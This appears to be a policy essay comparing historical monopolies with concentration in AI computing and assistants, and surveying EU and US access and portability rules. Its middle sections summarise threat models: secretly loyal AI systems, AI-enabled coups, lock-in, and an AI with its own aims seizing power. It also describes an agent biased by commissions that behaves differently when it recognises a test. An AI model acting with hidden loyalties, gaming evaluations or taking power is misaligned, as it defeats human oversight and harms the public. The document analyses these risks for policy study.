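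By the time the government sued, 14 railways owned the Association. Other railways could use its tracks, apparently at the same prices as the owners, but had no guaranteed right to. Any of the 14 could veto a new owner. When the Rock Island Railroad tried to buy the ferry company to gain its own route into the city, the owners bid against it. They eventually made the Rock Island an owner too, and the Association took over its ferry shares.

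The Association also charged extra for much of the freight that came from within about 100 miles and crossed the river. It exempted freight from East St Louis, on the other bank, so manufacturers in St Louis paid more than their neighbours to reach eastern customers.

The government wanted to split up the Association. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association of St. Louis* (1912), the Supreme Court decided that a single system was useful to the public, provided that it served every railway fairly. It ordered several changes:

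- Any railway could become an owner on the same terms as the existing ones.
- A railway that didn't want to become an owner could use the tracks on terms as nearly equal as possible.
- The owners no longer had to send all their river traffic through the Association.
- The Association had to end the special charge for nearby freight, unless it applied the same charge to similar freight from further away.
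- Railways could take disputes about access to a court.

The owners had a strong reason to cooperate, because the court would split the Association into its three original systems if they failed to agree on a suitable plan.

The ruling came more than six years after the government filed its case in November 1905, and another dispute in the same litigation reached the Supreme Court in 1924. The order ended the owners' veto without requiring each railway to build its own bridge, and the Association still operates today. It is much harder to tell whether the railways paid less than they would have if three systems had kept competing.

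A similar order could suit AI bodies that several companies run together, such as the Agentic AI Foundation, whose guaranteed board seats are all taken. But the Court said its decision depended largely on the extraordinary conditions at St Louis, where railways couldn't realistically build their own way across the river. By contrast, anyone can copy an open protocol, and a company that needs a data centre can build one in another state.

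### Airline screens that put the owner first

From the 1970s, large airlines supplied travel agencies with computer reservation systems for comparing and booking flights. American Airlines owned Sabre and United Airlines owned Apollo. By 1988 the two systems had 71 per cent of the market, according to the GAO, the investigative office of the US Congress.

Most travel agencies each relied on one reservation system, such as Sabre or Apollo, so an airline that left Sabre would have been unable to reach most customers of Sabre's agencies, even if it stayed on Apollo. The Department of Transportation concluded that the systems didn't need to compete for airlines. AI assistants could gain the same kind of power over shops. If most people use one assistant each, a shop has to deal with every popular assistant, however many there are.

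Before 1984, the airline reservation systems listed their owners' flights first, as GAO's *Impact of Computerized Reservation Systems* describes. Travel agents often booked from the top of the list to save time. Estimates from the period usually put the share of bookings made from the first screen at 70 to 90 per cent. Robert Crandall, president of American Airlines, told Congress in 1983 that favouring the airline's own flights had been the competitive reason for building Sabre, its reservation system.

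Even a small bias could be worth a lot of money. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported a claim that American would gain $120 million a year if each of about 50,000 Sabre terminals diverted one trip a month to it. That is 600,000 trips a year at $200 each. The diversion rate is an assumption, so the figure doesn't measure how much business American actually took.

In 1984 the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated airlines, banned biased displays. The rules ended the most obvious favouritism, but owners still had other advantages:

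- Competing airlines complained about high fees and said that the owners were using information about their bookings. United and American replied that their profits were a fair reward for a risky innovation.
- Agents could sometimes get more reliable information about the owner's flights, because the system was part of that airline's own computers.
- An airline could also benefit from a "halo effect", in which agencies that used its system sent it more passengers. The Department of Transportation (1988) studied how much this was worth.

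Airlines also learned to work around neutral rankings. Two partners could sell the same connecting flight under both their names, so that it appeared twice and pushed competitors further down the screen.

The rules lasted twenty years. By the early 2000s, the American airlines had sold their stakes in the systems and were selling many tickets on their own websites. By one estimate, the systems handled only about half of bookings. While the department was reviewing the rules, the American Antitrust Institute argued that they should also cover internet sellers, some of which airlines owned. According to the Federal Register, the department decided to let most of the rules expire on 31 January 2004 and to keep the ban on biased displays for six more months.

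Regulators could check an airline reservation system for bias by looking at its screen. If a slower, more expensive flight from the airline that owned the system appeared above a competitor's, they could ask why. An AI assistant may give every user a different answer and never show the products it rejected, so a ban on bias would be much harder to enforce. A neutral ranking is also easier to define for flights, which travel agents mainly compare by time and price, than for restaurants or legal advice.

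### Control through layers of ownership

Electricity companies had local monopolies because a second set of wires in every street would have been very expensive. In the 1920s investors combined these monopolies into national groups through holding companies, which own shares in other companies. Samuel Insull, who had started with Chicago's electricity supply, chaired boards that controlled utilities in 32 states.

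Holding companies let a small investor control a very large business. Suppose an electricity company has raised $64 million, half from lenders and half by selling shares. An investor can control it by buying a little over half of the shares, for about $16 million. If a holding company raises that $16 million in the same way, an investor can control both companies for about $4 million. If a second holding company raises that $4 million in the same way, an investor needs only about $1 million to control the whole $64 million business.

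The same structure made losses much worse. If the electricity company lost a quarter of its value, or $16 million, its shares would fall from $32 million to $16 million. The first holding company's stake would then be worth $8 million, the amount it owes its lenders, so its own shares and those of every company above it would be worthless.

Large utility groups had advantages, since big power stations were cheaper to run and lines between towns made the supply more reliable. But a state regulator could inspect a local utility and have little power over its parent company in another state. By 1932 three groups, including Insull's, controlled nearly half of the electricity generated in the United States, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Chasing the Devil Around the Stump*.

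Insull's group collapsed in the Depression. *From Insull to Enron* (2005) reports that 600,000 shareholders and 500,000 bondholders lost their investments. In 1935 Congress passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act, which made holding companies register with the Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission could restrict each group to one region and dissolve holding companies that served no useful local purpose.

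The companies fought the Act in court until the Supreme Court upheld the break-up provision in 1946. The Act broke up the national groups. Pérez-González (2014) found in *The 'Death Sentence,' Organizations, and Firm Performance* that over 40 per cent of the operating companies no longer belonged to any holding company. Households still had only one electricity supplier, so they continued to depend on state regulators for fair prices. Congress repealed the Act in 2005.

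Ownership ties could matter in AI too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which is also their customer. Treating these companies as independent when measuring market shares could miss some of their influence over one another. But an investment doesn't necessarily bring control. Insull's companies held enough votes to choose the boards of the companies below them, whereas Anthropic can still compete with Google and buy from other cloud companies.

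### How far the comparison with AI goes

Computing power and assistants need separate rows in a comparison, because customers depend on them in different ways.

| Hub | Cost of building another | Technical change | Ease of leaving | Rivals | Does it decide for users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell, 1907 | High, but many companies paid it | Moderate | Hard, because contacts stay behind | Thousands, usually one per city | No |
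| St Louis terminals, 1912 | Too high for one railway | Slow | Almost impossible | None | No |
| Airline screens, 1980s | High | Moderate until the internet | Hard for airlines | Five airline-owned systems in 1988 | Partly, by ranking flights |
| Electricity groups, 1932 | Very high | Slow | Impossible for most homes | A few groups, but one local supplier | No |
| AI computing power, 2026 | Very high at the frontier | Fast | Hard when capacity is scarce | Five owners with 71% of capacity at the end of 2025 | Usually no |
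| AI assistants, 2026 | Lower with an open-weight model | Very fast | Easy to try another, harder to move a history | Three with 84% of users, and many small ones | Often |

Fast technical change makes AI companies' positions less secure than that of the St Louis owners, which depended on the fixed location of a river. New AI models often overtake the leaders within months. But the same speed also makes slow remedies less useful. If a case against an AI company took as long as the St Louis case, several generations of models would be replaced before the ruling, and many of the companies it was meant to protect might have closed.

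The last column shows the largest difference. A telephone exchange connected callers to the number they asked for, even if its owner overcharged them. An AI assistant may choose which shop its user hears about and then place the order. Equal access therefore helped an independent telephone company more than it would help a shop that an assistant can reach but never recommends. Airline reservation screens are the closest precedent, although a travel agent still saw a list and made the final choice.

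These four monopolies are also a biased sample, because people write books and court opinions about the ones that lasted or did serious harm. Suppose 100 companies come to dominate a network and only 10 keep control for decades. If historians study all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, two-thirds of the cases they study will have lasted, although only a tenth of all cases did. Most people have forgotten the independent telephone companies that dominated their towns for a few years. An AI company with a large lead today could keep it for decades, as Bell did, or lose it within a few years, as those companies did.

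## Could commercial control become lasting political control?

Bell and the big electricity groups had enormous economic power, but they never took over the government. Congress and the courts could overrule them, and voters could replace Congress. Some researchers fear that the companies running AI systems, or a government that commands those companies, could escape such limits for good. Their concern rests on five claims:

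1. A few operators control the AI systems that most people and institutions use.
2. Governments, armies and companies come to depend on those systems.
3. AI replaces the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers have always needed.
4. The operators, or a government that commands them, use their power against the public.
5. Nobody can reverse the result.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people can delegate a great deal to AI and still keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system and the means to revise the arrangement. They therefore want a separate argument for each step from delegation to a lasting loss of control, and they don't put a probability on the outcome.

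Small disagreements about each of the five claims can add up to a large disagreement about the conclusion. Suppose an optimist gives each claim a 50 per cent chance of being true if the ones before it are, and a pessimist gives each 80 per cent. The chance that all five are true is then about 3 per cent for the optimist (0.5⁵) and about 33 per cent for the pessimist (0.8⁵). These figures are invented, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome, such as a government that could build its own AI without any commercial operator.

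### What dependence gives an operator

There is good evidence that a few companies supply most AI assistants and computing power, and that some of their customers would struggle to leave. There is much less evidence on how much governments depend on a single AI supplier, or how long it would take them to replace one.

Companies turn economic power into political influence, mostly through lobbying. But they still have to persuade officials, who can refuse, and they often need some public support. For example, when Congress exempted telephone companies from merger law in 1921, Kentucky's voters had already backed a similar change.

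80,000 Hours describes how commercial influence might grow into political control in a fictional scenario that starts in 2029. A company called Apex AI builds a system that matches human scientists at AI research. The US government, worried about China, puts all American AI development under one council, and Apex secures three of its nine seats. Apex also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another developer, the council's economic models forecast a collapse, and the proposal fails. The AI advisers are subtly biased towards Apex, but less advanced systems can't detect the bias.

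Apex never needs to use force in this scenario, because everyone who might stop it relies on its advice. But a lot has to go Apex's way. The council has to run all its AI on one company's technology, and journalists, opposition politicians and foreign governments have to lack an independent adviser good enough to spot the bias.

Competition between developers makes this less likely, since the council could use a second company's system to check the first system's forecast. 80,000 Hours accepts that strong competition could spread AI's benefits more evenly, but warns that the competition might not last. A developer that automated AI research could use its AI to build better AI and pull ahead before anyone else did the same.

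A lead matters more when progress is faster. The best open-weight models are currently about four months behind the best closed ones. A four-month lead makes an AI system about 1.26 times as productive as its rival if the amount of useful work such systems can do doubles every year, and 16 times as productive if it doubles every month.

In an extreme case, one company might outgrow the rest of the world economy. If a company earned 1 per cent of world income, which none does today, and doubled its income every year while everyone else's grew by 3 per cent, it would earn half of world income after about seven years and 99 per cent after about fourteen. 80,000 Hours calls this kind of route quite speculative. The company would need enough land and electricity, customers who could afford to keep buying, and governments willing to leave it alone.

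### When rulers stop needing people

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and tried to take power. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers who can refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to 80,000 Hours. A government that could use AI to do such work would need to persuade far fewer people.

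In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this argument to all of society. They think economies and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People can steer them deliberately, for example by voting or boycotting a company. Economies and states also need people's work, so they eventually fail if they don't meet people's basic needs.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. Most people get their money from work, and companies make what people want because they have money to spend. If AI did most of the work, Kulveit and colleagues expect much of the money now paid to workers to go elsewhere. Companies that insisted on close human supervision would lose business to those that didn't. A government that mainly taxed AI profits would have less reason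 to listen to its citizens. AI companies could also spend some of their growing income on changing laws and public opinion, which would make further automation easier.

This could happen without anyone planning it, and without people feeling poorer. Suppose an economy triples in size while workers' share of income falls from 60 to 20 per cent. Workers earn the same amount as before (60 units out of 100, then 60 out of 300), but four-fifths of all income now goes to someone else. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, people can't afford food or energy because AI systems outbid them for land and raw materials. Much of the power might even pass from the operators to the AI systems themselves, because people couldn't supervise so much fast and complicated work.

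Very little of this has happened yet, and forecasts of when AI could do all human work vary widely. 80,000 Hours cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to take over every occupation at 2116. Occupations consist largely of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

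It is also unclear that people lose their political power when they stop working. Pensioners can't go on strike, yet politicians court them because they vote. But pensioners live among people who work. Norway gets much of its public revenue from oil and gas and is still a democracy, but it was one before it found oil, and it still taxes wages. Kulveit and colleagues argue that it is hard to tell how much the need for human labour protects people, because every society so far has had that need.

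Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out resistance. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, each change reinforces the next, and nothing slows the process down. Jedlička argues that people have always interpreted new technologies, organised around them and fought over them. He suggests that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a political upheaval before the technology arrived, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money.

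Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the danger and work together to stop it, but they think companies' influence over politics and culture would make this difficult. Events so far partly support Jedlička, since the European Commission ordered Meta to readmit rival assistants to WhatsApp and an American judge suspended the transfer of taxpayers' addresses to ICE. But each intervention came months after the operator or agency had acted and dealt with a single dispute. A gradual loss of wages and influence would give a court much less to rule on. Conflict could also make matters worse, for example if a frightened government took emergency control of AI and never gave it up.

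### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, examine a faster route, in which a few people use AI to overthrow a government or escape its checks and balances. They describe three dangers:

- Leaders could have military and government AI systems trained to obey them instead of the law.
- Someone could secretly make a system loyal to one person or group, while it appeared to work normally for everyone else.
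- A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup.

This scenario assumes that AI can replace the people a coup normally needs, that armies and governments use it widely, and that their tests fail to catch the problem. Nobody has carried out such a coup. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Elsewhere, a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene, so a coup might not require controlling a whole army.

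The main accounts of these risks also share authors. Hadshar wrote the 80,000 Hours overview, and Finnveden wrote a well-known report on lock-in with two others. Agreement among these accounts is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

A company that wanted to seize power would have to overcome the state, which has police and soldiers and can take over a data centre. Stead and Hobbs call the recent dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models a "warning shot". If a government can force a developer to drop its restrictions, the developer is less likely to rule the country, but a head of state could misuse the developer's systems more easily. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that closer government oversight makes a corporate power grab harder and a government one easier.

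Governments could protect themselves by using several suppliers. If the army, the police and the intelligence service each bought AI from a different developer, a hidden loyalty in one system would not give anyone control of the others. This would help less if all three systems ran on the same cloud or came from the same underlying model. 80,000 Hours worries that disloyal AI systems could pass their loyalties on to the systems they help build.

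Coup leaders would have to trust the AI, which would put them in danger too. A reader who commented on *AI-enabled coups* argued that the leaders couldn't easily use people to control the AI during a coup, so a system with its own aims could take power. 80,000 Hours thinks this risk might deter some people, but it would deter only those who took it seriously.

80,000 Hours considers several reasons why people with unlimited power might not use it against the public, but doesn't find them very reassuring. Rulers with no fear of losing power would have less reason to silence their critics, AI might make everyone rich, and a single dominant developer would be under less pressure to neglect safety. However, 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits, and that well-meaning rulers would face no consequences if they changed their minds.

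### What joined systems add

AI could replace soldiers and officials even if every ministry ran its own unconnected system. Connecting the systems would let one instruction or update change the behavior of many institutions at once. The connections could also help a ruler find resistance before it spreads.

Hammond and colleagues use the term "network effects" in a different sense from economists, to mean that a small change to the agents in a network, or to the connections between them, can greatly change how the whole group behaves. An update to a shared model could have this effect. It might reach every ministry in an afternoon, whereas a ruler who wants loyal people in each one has to find and appoint them.

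Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if at least seven of ten agencies carry it out. Each agency leaves the decision to an AI system, which either obeys or refuses. The order's chance of success depends on whether the agencies use independent systems or the same one:

| Chance that a system obeys | Success with ten independent systems | Success with one shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 20% |
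| 50% | 17% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 90% |

A shared model helps the ruler a great deal when systems usually refuse, because one lucky result makes all ten agencies obey, but it is slightly worse for the ruler when systems usually obey, since one refusal means that all ten refuse. A shared model that reliably refused unlawful orders could therefore be a good safeguard, but only while nobody could change it to obey, and the person giving the order might well have the access to do that.

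Officials who want to resist an order usually have to find out who would join them. Suppose, for illustration, that an official has to sound out 20 colleagues, and the ruler has a 5 per cent chance of learning about each conversation. The chance that all 20 stay secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If an AI system that reads everyone's messages raises the risk to 20 per cent per conversation, that chance falls to about 1 per cent. This would be Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect inside a government, and linked databases could strengthen it by showing who had travelled or banked together. Officials could still meet in person, but that would be harder if they did nearly all their work through monitored systems.

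Joined systems are also fragile, which makes it harder for a ruler to keep control. Hammond and colleagues warn that errors can spread between agents and that one security failure can lead to others. A regime that ran its army, police and tax office on one network could lose all three to a single fault or hacker, perhaps when its opponents were ready to act. It could separate its most important systems, but it would give up some of the central control that made the network attractive.

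### Could anyone make such control permanent?

Rulers who planned to stay in power for ever have usually failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years. Earlier fears of permanent technological control haven't come true either. In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a party uses two-way television screens to help it rule for ever. The Soviet Union controlled broadcasting, printing and photocopiers, yet it collapsed in 1991.

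Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that AI could remove the main causes of such failures. They define AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They use "lock-in" to mean an event after which some important feature of humanity's long-term future, such as which values powerful people and institutions will hold, becomes far less uncertain. This is a much stronger meaning than a high cost of switching suppliers.

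A regime that wanted to last would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Computers can do this by storing several copies and using the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the chance that at least two of three are wrong is about 0.03 per cent. With five copies, the chance that at least three are wrong is about 0.001 per cent. These figures assume that the errors are independent, so the method gives no protection if every copy starts with the same flaw or an attacker changes them all.

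The regime would also need AI systems that kept pursuing those goals as they learned about a changing world. Forethought suggests testing the systems often, resetting them to an earlier state, and letting many slightly different ones vote on difficult decisions. It is less confident about this part, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue a chosen goal. Forethought warns that if developers build advanced AI anyway, the AI might end up in charge instead of the regime.

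Finally, the regime would have to defeat its opponents. Foreign powers have invaded countries or forced them to change. Japan, for example, almost completely suppressed guns until an American fleet arrived in 1853. Governments have also changed course when leaders died, when new technology altered people's values or when soldiers joined a rebellion. Forethought argues that a world government would have no foreign rivals, that AI systems don't age, and that automated forces loyal to the regime wouldn't rebel. Ageing may matter less than expected, though. An analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg, cited by Forethought, indicates that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer.

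Forethought thinks it more likely than not that, once AGI exists, a society could remain stable for a trillion years if it never met aliens. It considers the arguments strong enough to justify a probability of at least 20 per cent. These estimates are about whether such a society would be possible, not whether anyone will build one. The same methods could also protect democratic elections or basic rights.

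Forethought's claim that an institution could last for millions of years assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers have agreed to create it and let it defend itself. A company with half the users of AI assistants is nowhere near having that support. Even if Forethought is right that total control could last, the company would still have to gain it.

The writer Holden Karnofsky had similarly argued that advanced AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he called his discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no detailed technical report supported it. He could link only to informal notes by Riedel, who later helped write *AGI and Lock-in*. That report is much more thorough, but it still relies on reasoning about technology that doesn't exist.

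Forethought suggests that a regime could invest enough to survive for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for centuries. Its opponents could use the same decades to resist it. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain their influence. Whether the regime's control was permanent would therefore depend largely on whether there were still soldiers who could refuse an order, or a country whose computers the regime didn't control.

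## Would access and portability rules keep these networks open?

Governments can try to protect people's alternatives to an operator while those alternatives still exist. Most of the rules they have adopted or proposed for linked AI systems impose one or more of four duties:

- A company must let competitors' systems work with its own. This duty of interoperability addresses network effects, which give a large network a reason to refuse connections.
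- A company must let users take their data to another provider. This duty of portability lowers switching costs.
- A company must treat the firms that depend on it as well as it treats its own products. This addresses the conflict of interest of a supplier that competes with its customers.
- An agent must serve the person who uses it. This duty of loyalty addresses the hidden interests of the agent's developer.

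A company can fulfil one duty without solving the other problems. If Google let Elena, the shopper with the washing machine, run any assistant on her phone, the assistant she chose could still take secret commissions from shops. Even if that assistant were perfectly loyal to her, she might find it hard to move her data elsewhere.

### Opening Android to other assistants

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) is the main law of this kind already in force. It applies to "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses need in order to reach customers. Google has had to comply since March 2024, and on 16 July 2026 the European Commission specified how the law applies to AI on Android phones. About 60 per cent of European mobile users have an Android phone.

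The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page lists 11 features that Google had largely kept for its own assistant, Gemini, and must open to other assistants. Suppose Elena installs another company's assistant and wants it to order her groceries. She can wake it with a spoken word while the screen is off. With her permission, it reads her shopping list, opens the supermarket's app in a hidden window and presses the buttons while she does something else on the phone. The assistant can also run its own AI model on the phone, with the same access to the hardware as Google's models.

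Google can't charge for any of this or require Elena to make the assistant her default. When Google adds to one of the 11 features, it must give competitors the addition at the same time as Gemini. But app developers still choose which stored data and tasks to share with assistants, and phone makers can preinstall a favoured assistant.

Elena can't do any of this yet. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes, and until August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. It can also challenge the decision in court.

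A second decision, described in the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), requires Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, including chatbots that search the web. The requirement applies from January 2027, and a formula sets the price. Portability can't replace this sharing, because one person's search history is of little use for improving a search engine.

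Neither decision carries a fine, but the Commission can penalise breaches of the DMA separately. A week later, it fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting how app developers point customers to cheaper offers elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The two fines total well under 1 per cent of the annual revenue of Google's parent company.

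### Leaving a cloud provider

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers cloud companies of every size. A provider can require at most two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then help with the move and normally finish its part within 30 days, or within seven months if a faster move is technically impossible. Until 12 January 2027 it can charge no more than the move costs it, and after that it can't charge at all, even for transferring the data. The Act does less for customers who use two clouds side by side, because providers can still pass on the cost of transferring their data.

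The transfer fee is often a small part of the cost of switching providers. Suppose a company would pay $25,000 to take 500,000 gigabytes out of one cloud, at 5 cents a gigabyte. If ten engineers also need six months to adapt its software, at $10,000 each per month, that adds $600,000, so abolishing the fee saves the company only 4 per cent of the total. The Act also requires providers to offer open interfaces and common data formats, which could save some of the engineers' time. But a company that has adjusted a closed AI model to its own needs can probably take only the examples it used to adjust it, since the model belongs to the developer.

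The Commission may add stricter rules for the two largest providers, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. It opened investigations into both in November 2025 and proposed in June 2026 to designate them as gatekeepers, although neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds. It cited lock-in and high switching costs, and found that a provider's AI tools had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud (The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*).

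TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way* reports Amazon's reply that the market is competitive and that the Data Act already deals with interoperability. It puts the two companies' combined share of the European market at 55 per cent. Microsoft objects that regulators are ignoring Google's growing cloud business. On 30 November, CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper* reported that the Commission would confirm the gatekeeper designations within weeks. The companies would then have six months to comply.

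### Assistants that the DMA may not cover

When the Commission reviewed the DMA in April 2026, it decided not to add generative AI to the list of services the law covers (Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*). It can still act when a gatekeeper builds AI into a service already on the list, or when an AI product fits an existing category such as virtual assistants (Perkins Coie's *The European Commission's First Review of the Digital Markets Act*).

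Google must open Android to ChatGPT, but OpenAI currently has no matching duty to open ChatGPT to shops or to competitors' services, although ChatGPT has more users than Gemini. *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents* points out that a standalone assistant might stay outside the DMA however important it became. The paper is from the International Center for Law and Economics, a research group that is generally sceptical of new competition rules.

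France's competition authority would nevertheless rather use existing laws than write new ones. The six recommendations in its July 2026 opinion are advice, which nobody has to follow. The Autorité de la concurrence wants:

1. regulators to apply existing rules fully, try guidance before legislation, and make any new rules at EU level
2. competition authorities to watch large companies' investments in competing agent developers, the default agents on devices, and the criteria agents use to rank products
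3. the Commission to consider bringing marketplaces for AI models, such as those run by cloud companies, under the DMA
4. public bodies to help users compare agents, and to study how the agents work
5. companies to let outside agents work with their services, and to let users change agents without losing much information or function
6. open and transparent groups, which no dominant company controls, to write the standards for shopping by agent

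The fifth recommendation covers much of what Elena would need to change assistants, but it relies on companies to act voluntarily. The third could help small model developers get noticed, because a marketplace owner would have to display their models on fair terms.

### American drafts and proposals

The United States has no comparable law. In June 2026 Senator Mark Warner published a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) calls it the first draft federal law on the power of AI agents. The draft would require any online platform with at least 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States to maintain an interface for outside agents. A customer could then choose her own agent to shop on Amazon, and Amazon would have to admit it on fair and non-discriminatory terms.

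The draft would also set rules for agents, including those that platforms supply. An agent's provider would have to register it with the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. The agent could not benefit its provider at the user's expense or pass its authority to another agent without permission, and it would have to keep a record of its actions for the user. Independent bodies could certify agents. If someone sued the provider of a certified agent, the court would presume the agent had met its duties unless the plaintiff proved otherwise.

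Goodman thinks it is very hard to verify that an agent is loyal. A user's own records may not help much. Suppose one brand's washing machine is the best choice for 30 per cent of shoppers, but an agent recommends it to 40 per cent because the brand pays a commission. Elena can't tell from her one purchase whether the commission made a difference. A certifier who sent 1,000 suitable test requests would expect an honest agent to recommend the brand about 300 times and the biased agent about 400 times, a gap far too large to be chance. But the certifier would need to know which machine was best each time, and the agent might behave differently if it recognised the test.

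The draft is far from becoming law. Warner introduced a similar bill in 2019 to open up social networks, but Congress never passed it.

The draft doesn't address the firms that build applications on someone else's model. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, a Brookings Institution article by Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026), proposes barring model developers from "unjust discrimination" in price, speed or quality. Under these rules, developers could not cut off a customer for competing with them in another area, or use customers' data to copy those customers' products. Ramzanali and Wheeler compare this with the duties American law placed on railways and telephone companies. They cite an estimate that firms paid over $37 billion for access to AI models in 2025, three times as much as a year earlier.

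Such a rule might well have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. It is less clear that the rule would have protected xAI, which was using Claude to help build a competing model, because a developer could argue that refusing such help is not unjust.

Discrimination can also be harder to see than a refusal. Suppose a model developer charges outside firms $30 for a programmer's monthly requests, which cost only $12 to process. If the developer sells its own coding application for $20, it makes $8 per customer. An outside firm that matched this price would lose $10 per customer, even though it still had access to the model. To apply the rule, a regulator would need to inspect the developer's accounts and decide what the developer should charge its own application for using the model. The regulator could check for differences in speed more easily, by sending the same requests through the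 developer's application and an outside one.

### How earlier access rules turned out

Customers who changed mobile phone companies used to lose their number. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, by Cho, Ferreira and Telang, covers 15 EU countries that began letting customers keep their numbers at different times, which makes it easier to separate the effect of the rule from other changes. It estimates that the rule lowered prices by at least 7.9 per cent. *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (Park, 2011) compares American plans before and after the US rule took effect in November 2003. Within seven months, prices had fallen by about 7 per cent for the plans with the most minutes but only 1 per cent for those with the fewest.

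*Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (Lyons, 2006) compared countries and found that more customers switched providers when they could keep their numbers, but only where the transfer took five days or less. A legal right to keep a number can therefore have little effect if the procedure is slow or awkward.

Number portability had an advantage that AI rules will lack. A phone number works the same way on every network, and because the networks connect to one another, customers can still call everyone they know after they switch.

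Open banking in the United Kingdom dealt with more complicated data. In 2016 the Competition and Markets Authority found that only 3 per cent of personal customers changed banks in a year. It ordered the nine largest banks to give other authorised firms access to customers' accounts if the customers agreed, and to fund a body to write common technical standards. The service started in January 2018. It had about 1 million users two years later, 10 million by July 2024 and 15 million by July 2025, according to the body that runs it. That is more than a quarter of British adults, although the count can include the same person more than once.

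Most of these people kept their bank and used their existing accounts with other companies' budgeting, lending and payment apps. The national service for switching current accounts has usually handled around a million switches a year, both before and after open banking began. An AI access rule might work similarly, with people keeping their main assistant but letting competitors do more for them, and it might also take years, as open banking did.

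Moure and colleagues propose open banking as a model for AI. If users agreed, approved developers would get free access to the data those users had built up with gatekeepers and major model developers. They acknowledge that bank records are much more standardised than conversations, computer code and habits, so someone would first have to define which data the rule covers.

The DMA's messaging rules have achieved less so far. Since March 2024 Meta has had to let other messaging services connect to WhatsApp if they ask. The first two, BirdyChat and Haiket, became available to WhatsApp's European users only in November 2025, and both were tiny. The better-known services Signal and Threema had declined, saying that a connection would weaken their users' privacy. Requiring a large company to open its network doesn't help much if competitors don't want to connect.

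### What Elena could take with her

Von Thun, in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger*, argues that an agent with a detailed picture of its user and links to their accounts is much harder to leave than a simple chatbot. Suppose Elena has used her assistant for three years and has found a better one. The old assistant lets her export her chat history and nothing else. These invented figures show how long she would need to replace everything by hand:

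| What the old assistant has | Time to replace it | In the export? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat history | 3 hours | Yes |
| Connections to 12 accounts, at 10 minutes each | 2 hours | No |
| 36 standing permissions, at 5 minutes each | 3 hours | No |
| Learned preferences | 12 hours, mostly spent correcting mistakes | No |

The export reduces the time she needs to switch from 20 hours to 17. If she values her time at $15 an hour, the cost of switching falls from $300 to $255. If the new assistant is worth $10 a month more to her and she looks two years ahead, she would gain $240 by switching. That is less than $255, so she would stay with the old assistant even though she could export every conversation she had with it.

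The other items are hard to export for different reasons. When Elena connected her email, the email service gave the assistant a digital key that only that assistant can use. Putting such keys in a file would be dangerous because anyone who stole the file could open all her accounts. So she has to log in to each service again from the new assistant, and some services may not accept it.

Her permissions are instructions such as "buy washing powder when it costs less than $15" or "never email my manager without asking me". The old assistant could easily list them, but without a common format the new one might misunderstand them. A small mistake could cost her money or embarrass her.

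An AI assistant can work out a user's preferences from years of corrections and choices. European data protection law lets people obtain the data they have provided, which regulators take to include records of what they did, but not the conclusions the company has drawn from those records. Some of what the assistant has learned may also exist only as numbers that its own model can use.

A good new assistant could recover some of this itself. If it worked out a third of Elena's preferences by reading her old conversations, it would save her another 4 hours. The total would fall to 13 hours, or $195, and she would switch. The effect of the same export could therefore vary greatly with how well a competitor can use it.

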